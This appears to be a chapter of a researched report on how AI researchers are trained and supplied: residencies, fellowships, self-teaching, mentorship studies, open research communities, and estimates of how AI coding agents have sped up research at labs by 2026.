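Google Brain started a one-year residency in 2016 for people with little or no background in machine learning. Residents read the literature, then designed and ran experiments on Google's computers. Metz and Liu (2017), who were both residents, describe the first year in *The Google Brain Residency Program*. One of their classmates had a background in statistics, physics and chemistry, and had never done deep learning or serious programming.

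Google's AI residency had grown from 27 people to nearly 100 at nine sites by 2019, according to *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019). Google then let residents extend their stay to 18 months.

Some early residencies prepared people for a doctorate. Meta (2022) recommended its one-year programme to people thinking of applying for a doctorate, and its residents were typically recent graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree. Apple still runs a one-year residency, and it aimed its 2025 programme at people with advanced degrees.

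OpenAI's residency is a more direct way into a job. When it launched in 2022, OpenAI said the residency would replace two earlier programmes and move away from taught courses, with residents working alongside its teams on active projects. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that the company looks for people from subjects such as physics and neuroscience, and doesn't want people who are pursuing doctorates in machine learning or already work at other AI labs. It doesn't require a degree, but it sets the same standard in mathematics and programming as for permanent staff. Residents earn $210,000 a year, pro rata.

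OpenAI takes only about 30 residents a year. Lazarus repeats an estimate, which has no clear source, that about 2,000 people in the world can advance the largest language models. If that is roughly right, and every resident eventually joined the group, the programme would enlarge it by 1.5% a year. A group of that size would probably lose more than 30 people a year to management and retirement.

OpenAI called its residency a "talent discovery engine" in its 2026 advertisement. The description is fair, because the programme lasts six months and accepts only people who already meet its technical standard. Residents can learn how a lab works, but they must learn most of their mathematics and programming elsewhere.

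### Fellowships

The largest fellowships focus on AI safety, but they teach skills that apply to machine learning generally. MATS, a nonprofit programme, pairs each fellow with a working researcher for a three-month project. Its mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from independent research groups. Fellows who do well can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. The acceptance rate for this extension has recently been about 80%, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

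Getting in at the start is much harder. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. It used language models to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest. It then sent about 600 applicants for empirical research on to the mentors, who ranked those who had applied to work with them.

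MATS also offered these 600 applicants a test of research taste, and about 394 took it, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* One possible grade was "Cheated", for people who had misused AI tools.

Anthropic's fellowship began with a call in December 2024 for 10 to 15 people. It lasts four months and now runs several times a year. According to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), applicants go through reference checks, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows can spend about $15,000 a month on compute, or about $60,000 in total, which is almost as much as their pay. Anthropic evidently thinks that newcomers learn research by running experiments and need a substantial budget to do it.

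OpenAI started a similar fellowship for outside safety researchers in September 2026. Fellows get mentors, a stipend and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to the company's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). They will therefore see much less of how a frontier lab trains its models than OpenAI's residents do.

### What the programmes' results prove

The organisers of these programmes report impressive results.

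| Programme | Length | Places | Results the organisers report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain Residency, first class | 12 months | 27 | More than 30 papers; many stayed at Google, others began doctorates | Metz and Liu; Meckley |
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | About 30 a year | Nearly everyone who does well gets a job offer, and all had accepted by mid-2025 | Lazarus |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | More than 200 since early 2025 | Over 65% published their work; over 35% joined Anthropic | Anthropic |
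| MATS | 3 months, plus extension | 120 in summer 2026 | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety and related fields | MATS |

The figures don't show how much the programmes taught people. OpenAI's figure covers only residents who do well, and OpenAI doesn't give their number. Anthropic and MATS chose people who were already likely to succeed. Suppose half of a group of 120 fellows would have found work in AI safety without the programme. If 75% end up there, the programme can truthfully report that 90 of its alumni work in the field, but it has added only 30 people.

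MATS acknowledges that the 123 alumni who answered its 2025 survey were self-selected, and that most were successful or still in touch with the programme. It also warns that their opinions about how much the programme helped them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

A better test would copy the ICLR study and compare applicants who narrowly got into MATS with those who narrowly missed. MATS could run it because it already ranks applicants and keeps a waiting list. Following the waitlisted applicants for three years would show what happens to similar people without the fellowship.

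Selection can still be useful even if the training adds little. Machine learning gains a researcher when a programme recruits a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in physics, even if the physicist could already do research.

### Coming from engineering, physics or mathematics

Software engineers have usually entered the field through research engineering. They know how to build reliable systems but may never have designed an experiment. Physicists have often designed many experiments, but they may write poor code and know little about language models. AI systems that write code may reduce both the engineers' advantage and the physicists' handicap.

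Anthropic says that its fellows don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous work in machine learning, and that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well. Rumage adds that relevant experience still improves an applicant's chances.

For empirical research in summer 2026, MATS scored applicants 50% on research skill, 35% on technical skill and 15% on soft skills. Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics counted for only 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant.

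Suppose two applicants are scored out of 100 on each skill. One is a physicist who is an excellent researcher and mathematician but has little experience of machine learning. The other is a master's student with a solid grounding in the field.

| | Physicist | Master's student in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill | 90 | 65 |
| Machine learning engineering | 40 | 75 |
| Software engineering | 60 | 70 |
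| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Soft skills | 70 | 70 |
| Total if experience matches the project | not applicable | 68 |
| Total if experience is in a neighbouring area | 69 | not applicable |
| Total if experience is distant | 57 | not applicable |

The student comes out well ahead if MATS treats the physicist's research as distant, but the physicist comes out just ahead if MATS treats it as neighbouring. Raising the physicist's score for machine learning engineering from 40 to 75 would take a lot of study and add only about 6 points, whereas moving from distant to neighbouring adds 11. So the physicist would gain more from finishing one small project close to the mentors' work, or from applying to mentors whose questions resemble physics, than from taking more courses.

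### Teaching oneself

Free courses let people start without having to get past a selection committee. The best known is probably fast.ai's, which assumes school mathematics and about a year of programming experience. Students train a working model in the first lesson, then learn step by step what the software was doing, which is roughly the reverse of the order in a university course.

Anyone can start an open course, so there is no list of entrants and there are no outcome figures like those for MATS. Many people do learn about AI this way. Stanford HAI finds that people are acquiring AI skills outside formal education, but that in most countries basic AI literacy has grown faster than engineering skills. A course also can't give students practice running a thousand-chip cluster that keeps failing, or someone to tell them when an experiment isn't worth running.

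Self-taught people need a way to show employers what they can do. Keller Jordan did this by setting up a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. The contest suits people without a lab because the model has only 124 million parameters, and a 2.2-minute run on eight H100 chips uses about 0.3 GPU-hours.

Jordan and other contributors developed the Muon optimizer for the speedrun. Most of the parameters in a language model sit in large matrices, and each training step changes every matrix a little. Mathematicians can break such a change *G* into directions and sizes:

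*G* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>

The matrices *U* and *V* hold the directions, and Σ holds the size of the change in each. Usually a few directions have far larger changes than the rest. Muon replaces *G* with an approximation of *UV*<sup>T</sup>, which makes all the sizes roughly equal, so the model also learns from directions in which it would otherwise barely change. Jordan, Jin and colleagues reported in *Muon* (2024) that this made the speedrun record 1.35 times as fast.

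Jordan and his collaborators announced the Muon optimizer in a post on his website, and he went on to join OpenAI. According to the blogger varunneal, Chinese labs later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. Jordan has said that he sees no relationship between publishing an impressive paper about an optimizer and the optimizer working, and that he trusts only speedruns.

The audits of published optimizers give him some support. In a speedrun, the baseline is the current record, which many people have tried to beat, and anybody can rerun the winning code. In one part of the contest, a result also has to clear a statistical threshold that guards against lucky runs, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has set coding agents to work on that part.

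A commenter on the LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 Months* thought speedrun work was unlikely to make large-scale training much more efficient, and compared it to a hobbyist finding better ways to grow E. coli. Muon is a strong counterexample, but most speedrun improvements have not spread in the same way.

Jordan is a single example, and he had already published a conference paper when he started the contest. Nobody has counted the contestants who put in similar effort and received no offer. Public work is probably most useful to people who have already learned to do research, since it lets an employer check their ability without relying on a degree.

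### The supply at the top

The best recent count of leading researchers comes from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The study sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote papers for NeurIPS 2025 and used AI tools to help trace their careers. It treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

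| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |

China trained more of these authors and kept more of them. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this rise to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules. People with American first degrees made up 13% of the sample, and 89% of them worked in the United States. About two thirds of the authors working in the United States must therefore have taken their first degree elsewhere.

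The study also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025. This figure counts everyone who has ever moved, not only those who moved that year. Of the sample of just over 10,000, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had studied there, and the difference of 21 points is almost exactly the reported gain. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, however, has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to data in the Stanford HAI report.

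NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of authors working in the United States probably rose even though America's share fell.

Counting conference authors also misses people who are important to frontier labs. Engineers who keep large training runs going may never write a paper, and the labs publish less than they used to. If American companies hire more of the best researchers and keep their work secret, those researchers drop out of the count and China's share rises, even if nobody moves between countries. Google was the leading institution in 2022 and Peking University was in 2025, which could reflect better work in Beijing, more secrecy at Google, or both. The study also gives the first author of an excellent paper the same weight as the eighth author of a minor one.

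### From universities to companies

Companies have long drawn researchers out of universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to American census records on pay and employment for 42,000 AI researchers. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Young researchers leaving for large, established companies drove the rise in moves from universities.

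Pay is an obvious reason to choose industry over universities. Between 2001 and 2019, the earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Ordinary salaries differ too. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that people with doctorates can earn up to five times as much in corporate research as professors, who average $155,000.

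The share of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs at companies fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Companies hired almost the same number in both years (280 and 288), while the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities to companies. The figures challenge it only for new graduates, because they don't include professors who leave later. They also don't show whether universities kept their best graduates.

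Researchers who move to companies publish much less. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, five years after moving, researchers at the six big companies publish 57% fewer papers than they would have if they had followed the same path as those who took tenure-track jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found a 65% fall after a permanent move to industry, along with a large rise in patents. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, though they warn that researchers may publish unusually large numbers of papers just before they move, which would inflate the estimate. Those who move produce more of the most highly cited AI papers, so the loss in useful public research may be smaller than the loss in papers.

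Losing teachers to companies may matter more in the long run. A professor who supervises six doctoral students at a time, each for five years, would train 24 researchers over 20 years. If the professor joins a company instead, the company gains an experienced researcher now, but the field loses any of those students who cannot find another supervisor with room for them.

Miserocchi and colleagues cite research by Gofman and Jin showing that students started fewer companies after technology firms hired away their AI professors. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, add that universities and the public may lose the expertise needed to govern what the labs build. Chandar and Frazier both stayed in academia while friends and colleagues left, so they are not neutral, but they have seen these departures first-hand.

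When researchers leave universities for companies, some teaching moves with them. Many of the hundred or so mentors in MATS's summer programme are lab employees, and company residencies also depend on lab employees to teach. But these programmes take a few hundred people a year, choose those who need the least teaching, and last months instead of years.

### Whether a doctorate is needed

Many published researchers have no doctorate. Among the computer science authors whom Miserocchi and colleagues matched to online profiles, 56% reported a doctorate and another 31% had a master's as their highest degree. Among leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 42% have a doctorate, 34% a master's and 12.5% a bachelor's, according to Stanford HAI. Some people without doctorates are still students and will earn one later, so these figures understate how many people eventually get a doctorate.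 The figures also count people who lead research together with people who helped on a single paper.

Employers have loosened their requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and MATS all put demonstrated ability ahead of credentials, and DeepSeek hired doctoral students before they had finished their degrees. But an employer that doesn't require a doctorate may still mostly hire people who have one. Among MATS applicants, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts. The figure for summer 2026 was 8%, but the education levels for that cohort add up to only 75% of applicants, so the fall is probably a recording error.

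A few hours of tests can show that somebody writes fast training code, but the ability to judge which problems are worth a year's work is harder to prove and takes longer to learn. In Anthropic's programme, mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and help to shape them. That is sensible for a four-month fellowship, but it gives fellows little practice in finding good questions themselves, which is much of what a doctorate should teach.

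In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year, including a two-year staff position for researchers who want to develop their own agenda without doing a doctorate. It expects most applicants to have a serious body of work already, so the residency won't replace the early years of a doctorate.

A doctorate is therefore not necessary for getting into the field, especially for strong engineers. It is much less clear whether a doctorate makes people better researchers, because nobody has compared similar people who took different routes. The choices of people who had both options are some evidence. Some of Google's first residents still chose to begin a doctorate after a year of doing research with the company's chips.

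## What mentors and research communities contribute

A doctoral student gets several years of an experienced researcher's attention, which a course or a public contest can't provide. If that attention greatly speeds up learning, the number of good mentors limits how many researchers the field can train, even if more people apply.

Mentors matter most for passing on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a work of economic theory, assumes that people acquire this knowledge by working with those who have it, and that trial and error alone is an inefficient substitute. This assumption needs support from elsewhere, but it fits what researchers report about their own training.

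### What a learner gets from a mentor

People learn fastest when they see the results of their decisions quickly. Buggy code fails within minutes, and a small experiment gives results within hours, but a researcher may need months to find out whether a project was worth starting. *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of notes by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, points out that researchers therefore get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

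A mentor can give an opinion on a project idea much sooner than a beginner could test it. A beginner who finishes a project every three months learns only four times a year how good their choices were. If the beginner and a mentor each score the beginner's list of 20 ideas out of ten, the beginner gets 20 comparisons in an afternoon. The most useful are those where the scores differ, because the beginner can ask why. The beginner can also guess the mentor's answer to each question before a weekly meeting. Both exercises teach the beginner to agree with the mentor, who may be wrong or may have good judgement only about a different kind of research.

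A mentor can also supply the first problem, so that a beginner can practise running experiments before having to choose good problems. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, first wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) as advice for the company's fellows in 2017. He ranks choosing the right problem above technical skill but sees no shame in working on other people's ideas. He recommends that most researchers start from something they want to make possible, because those who start from the latest papers tend to have the same ideas as other readers.

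Schulman began his doctorate with a problem from his adviser, Pieter Abbeel, who wanted robots that could handle soft objects such as rope and cloth. Schulman worked out his own approach to it, then picked his own goal, teaching a simulated humanoid to run. That work led to PPO, a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI later used to train language models from human feedback.

Mentors pass on debugging habits too. When a program scores 99%, a beginner may start writing the paper, while an experienced researcher will first ask whether the test examples were also in the training data. For people without a mentor, Schulman suggests reimplementing published methods and comparing the scores, so they can tell when their code is wrong. This works best with results that other people have reproduced, because many papers did badly in the 2026 audits.

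Knowing when to give up is harder. A promising idea can show no sign of working because one detail is wrong, while others will never work however long someone spends on them. In Schulman's experience, switching projects too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. He keeps a daily notebook and reviews it every week or two, partly to notice when he has been jumping between half-finished projects.

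Beginners may do better to drop failing projects quickly. Someone practising on projects of a few days each loses little by dropping one, and learns more from ten small failures than from a month spent rescuing a badly chosen idea. Schulman's warning against dropping projects applies better to those that take months. A mentor who has seen similar ideas fail can judge whether a project deserves another week, which a beginner usually can't.

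Finally, mentors introduce people to employers and collaborators. In a reference, a mentor who has watched someone work for months can tell an employer things that a published paper doesn't show. But the field gains nothing if the reference only moves one good applicant ahead of another.

Schulman observes that the most important work tends to come in bursts from a few research groups. He thinks this is because their members learn from more expertise around them, not because they are dramatically cleverer than other researchers. But the same pattern would appear if those groups simply recruited the best people, so showing that mentors make a difference takes a more careful comparison.

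### Students of future prizewinners

Good mentors attract good students, so their students' success alone is weak evidence that the mentoring helped. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to address this problem using records of 37,157 mentors and students who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They grouped similar mentors by 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who finished before the prize could not have chosen that mentor because of it, so they should have been about as talented as the other mentors' students.

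Ma and colleagues found that students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes as other students. After controlling for other differences, such as the student's own citations and collaborators, they found that these students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to enter the American National Academy of Sciences. These figures may understate what the mentors taught, because a good mentor could have improved a student's citations and collaborators.

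Studies of prizewinning mentors may overstate how much those mentors contribute to their students' success. Strong students may have known which professor was doing the most exciting work long before citations or prizes showed it, and chosen to work with that professor. A famous mentor can also nominate former students for prizes, even those who left ten years before the mentor won one.

The two groups of students started out similarly, at least in the jobs they got. About 5% of each group got jobs at universities in the top rank, and about 65% at universities in the next. For roughly the first ten years, the future prizewinners' students did worse than the others, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, but then they overtook them. If machine learning is similar, a fellowship that follows its alumni for two years could easily rank its mentors in the wrong order.

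Students of mentors who had many students did worse, which suggests that a mentor's attention matters. Students also did better if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them. In the model, writing every paper with the mentor rather than none lowered the log odds of a prize by 1.5. This multiplies the odds by about 0.22, so a 5% chance of a prize would fall to just over 1%. Students who stay close to their mentors may have been less original to begin with, but the result doesn't support the idea that mentors should train students to be like them.

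### Students whose professors were gone

Nazi Germany's dismissal of professors provides better evidence, because it changed the quality of universities for reasons unrelated to their students. A law passed in April 1933 forced Jewish and "politically unreliable" people out of the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Work by those 41 accounted for 47% of the citations to all 224. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors, while Munich lost none.

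*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) follows all 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938. It compares the change in students' results in departments that lost professors to dismissal with the change in other departments. If, for example, the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal fell from 30% to 20% in the affected departments and from 20% to 18% in the others, the dismissals would explain 8 points of the 10-point fall, because the other 2 points happened everywhere.

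The table shows how much students gained when the average quality of their department's professors, measured by citations, was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Gain from one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points |
| Received any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points |
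| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are very large, and the students couldn't have caused them by choosing better departments. Part of the damage may have come from losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation. But in some departments the dismissed professors had fewer citations than their colleagues, so the dismissals raised the average quality of the faculty. This happened at Aachen's technical university, which lost three of its seven professors. Such differences between departments help to separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of disruption.

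Waldinger measured whole departments, so the effect he found includes lectures, contacts and conversations with fellow students as well as supervision. Supervisors themselves probably mattered, because Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that students of highly cited professors suffered most.

### Colleagues who lost a star

Established researchers seem to depend less on any one person. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these scientists' collaborators with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. After a star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

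Azoulay and colleagues stress that the collaborators already held faculty posts, so this is not a study of mentoring, but it helps to show what an eminent colleague provides. If introductions were the main benefit, people who had worked with the best-connected stars should have lost most, but they did not. Collaborators whose research topics were close to the star's lost more than the others, so the main loss was probably the star's ideas.

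*Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the Nazi dismissals, found a similar difference between age groups. The quality of the local department mattered a great deal for doctoral students but not for professors' output. Professors depended on their co-authors, who could be anywhere.

Mentors after the first can matter too. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as doctoral students and as postdocs, and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than doctoral mentors did. However, postdocs have a record that mentors can judge, so the best mentors may have been choosing the most promising people.

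### The missing test in machine learning

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of mentors in machine learning, even in 2025 or 2026. Recent work still relies on other fields. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), for example, uses bioscience data. The ICLR comparison of accepted and rejected authors measured how a paper affects a career and did not examine who taught the author.

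Mentors may matter less in machine learning than in 1930s mathematics, because a beginner can test an idea on a rented chip and get a result the same day. But they may also matter more, because so much knowledge about large training runs stays inside a few companies. To find out, a fellowship could use a lottery to assign each applicant ranked highly by two mentors to one of them, then compare what each mentor's fellows achieve over several years. Few applicants would object, since both mentors wanted them.

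### How fast the number of mentors can grow

If mentors matter, their number limits how fast a field can train people well. The following illustration uses assumed figures. Each mentor trains four people a year, one in ten of those trainees becomes a mentor, and a tenth of existing mentors stop every year. With 100 mentors, there are 400 trainees, of whom 40 become mentors, while 10 mentors leave. The next year there are 130, so the number grows by 30% a year:

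growth = (trainees per mentor × share who become mentors) − share of mentors who leave

Some frontier labs have doubled or tripled their staff within a year. If a lab starts with 100 staff and 10 mentors, and the number of mentors grows 30% a year, it has 22 mentors after three years. By then it has 800 staff, or 36 per mentor, if staff numbers double every year, and 2,700, or 123 per mentor, if they triple.

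The table shows what it would take for mentors to keep up, if a tenth of them still leave every year.

| Trainees per mentor a year | Share who become mentors | Growth in mentors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 100% (doubling) |
| 4 | 52.5% | 200% (tripling) |
| 11 | 10% | 100% (doubling) |
| 21 | 10% | 200% (tripling) |

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that students would do worse if each mentor took on more of them. Malmgren (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, similarly found that mathematicians who trained few students produced students who went on to train 37% more people than expected. The average number of students per mentor also stayed about the same over 60 years, so mathematicians don't seem to have found a way to teach more people each. Even four people a year per mentor may be optimistic for machine learning, as the MATS summer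 programme has barely more than one fellow per mentor.

Trainees also need time before they can teach. If they need two more years of experience than in the illustration, the number of mentors grows by only about 18% a year.

The comparison exaggerates the shortage at the labs in other ways. Many new employees don't do research, and many of those who do have already trained elsewhere. A lab that hires a professor gains a mentor immediately. In a young field, it also doesn't take long to know more than most people. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely fast. He credited his own rise mostly to luck and good timing.

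A beginner doesn't always need a famous mentor. The first author of a recent paper can often explain what went wrong during the project, and probably has more time to answer an email. Such people may be good at teaching experimental technique before they are good at choosing problems, so a field that relies on them heavily can train many competent experimenters but few who choose problems well.

Mentoring also takes time from research. A mentor with four trainees who each need three hours a week spends about a third of the working week on them. A lab that wants results this quarter has a reason to limit how much its best people mentor, although in two years it may need the people they would have trained.

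### Four open research communities

Open research communities let people without a mentor nearby join projects online, usually as unpaid volunteers. Four of the best-known communities organised their work very differently.

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group chat whose members wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and give it away. Anyone could read the discussions, and volunteers picked tasks that interested them. They put together the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, then trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in 2022. Many other researchers still use the software they wrote for testing language models.

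BigScience was a single project with a planned end. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers for a year from May 2021, in working groups on subjects such as data, model design and evaluation. They built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that covered 46 human languages.

Masakhane, founded in 2019, works on African languages, which large companies had mostly neglected. People who spoke a language but had no training in machine learning could collect and check translations, while others trained small models on free online services. By 2020 the group had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and in 2021 it released data in ten languages for training models to recognise names.

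ML Collective, which Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski set up in 2020, has no central project. Its members present unfinished work at open meetings, look for collaborators and discuss papers in a weekly reading group. Researchers with no employer or university can list it as their affiliation on papers. Its contribution is harder to see than BLOOM because it is spread across many people's papers.

Some participants moved into research jobs. Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, joined OpenAI, and two others, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, helped to start the AI safety company Conjecture. But many of those who succeeded already had a job or a doctoral place in the field. Teven Le Scao and Lucile Saulnier worked on BLOOM as Hugging Face employees before they joined the French lab Mistral. David Adelani was a doctoral student when he led Masakhane's work on names, and he is now a professor at McGill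 University. Most people who join an open chat only read it, and nobody has a record of what became of them, so these careers don't show how often a community turns a beginner into a researcher.

The communities changed or ended for different reasons. BigScience ended in 2022 because it had trained its model. EleutherAI's founders left for paid work, and in 2023 it became a nonprofit with its own staff. Its original purpose had also become much less urgent, because companies such as Meta had begun to release stronger models than volunteers could train. Masakhane has probably lasted as a volunteer network partly because companies were slower to take over its work.

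### Compute, time and attention

Research communities depend on other organisations' chips for large projects. EleutherAI used hardware from Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth about €3 million. The run used 384 chips for nearly four months, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Two years later, Meta used about 28 times as many GPU-hours, on better chips, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Even a very well-organised community can't give its members practice at that scale, and one without a donor has to choose questions that need little compute, as Masakhane mostly did.

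Volunteers also have less time than fellows. A three-month fellowship at 40 hours a week provides about 520 hours of practice. Someone who can spare five hours a week after work needs two years to do as much, and by then some of the machine learning they learned at the start will be out of date. People with savings or few other obligations can give more time, so they have an advantage in communities that anyone can join.

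Even within a research community, some people get more help than others. Nobody has to answer a beginner's question, and those who do tend to help people like themselves. *Implicit Mentoring* (2022) studied informal teaching in open-source software projects, where volunteers review one another's code. It found a great deal of such teaching, most of which went unacknowledged by the projects, and more than 90% of it was between similar people. Research communities may differ, but they also depend on people choosing to help.

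A community can offer many advisers. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers more than 95,000 scientists and reports that doctoral students with several supervisors went on to train more students than those with one. Students whose supervisors came from very different specialities were more likely to train many people but also more likely to train none. Unlike strangers in a chat, these supervisors had a formal duty to the student.

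Uzzi, one of the researchers who studied future prizewinners, thinks mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face, and he worried in an interview with Kellogg Insight that remote work would harm students' careers. His data didn't test this. EleutherAI's members trained a 20-billion-parameter model while working together mostly online, but some of them could already write training software. Similarly, in the German evidence, professors did well with distant co-authors, while students needed good people in their own department. An online community is more like a network of co-authors than a department, so it probably helps people who can already do research more than those still learning how.

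## Whether AI systems end the shortage of skilled people

Mentors and communities train new researchers slowly. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through long tasks, add research labour as fast as a company can pay for it. By late 2026 they had greatly eased the shortage of people to write code and run experiments, but had done much less to ease the shortage of people who can choose good problems and tell whether finished work is right.

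### From eight times the code to faster research

The eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic is the best-known sign of the change. Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. They think the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

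OpenAI's use of agents has grown even faster. The share of its research compute going to internal coding rose a hundredfold, but from an undisclosed level, so the amount of work agents do is more useful to know. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, puts the October figure at 5.7 per researcher. Neither figure measures how much of the agents' work was worth doing.

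Kwa (2026), in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, estimated what eight times the code means for research. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before agents arrived, and that agents speed up nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, the researcher's output rises by

*U* = *M*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that coding used to take. Eight to the power of 0.5 is about 2.8. The answer stays within 3% of that for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so agents must have sped up coding by far more than eight times to produce all that code. That leaves researchers much more time for everything else.

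The estimate falls if the new code is worse. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives an uplift of about 2. People also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their experiments. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

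Research also needs chips, so a lab speeds up by less than its researchers do. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. By that rule, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much AI helped them in early 2026. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, reported the smallest gains in the 2026 survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

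| What is measured | Estimated gain from AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times | Favaro and Clark |
| Output, in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff | 4 times | Favaro and Clark |
| Speed on tasks, 349 technical workers | 3 times | METR |
| Value of work, the same workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| One researcher's output, inferred from Anthropic's code | about 2.5 times | Kwa |
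| Research speed with the same chips | about 1.7 times | calculated from Kwa's figures |

The gains are smaller on measures closer to research progress, but even the smallest gain is large for a change that took less than two years.

Agents are also much better at some tasks than others. In November OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. According to OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

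### Projects with a score to raise

AI agents do best when a program can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

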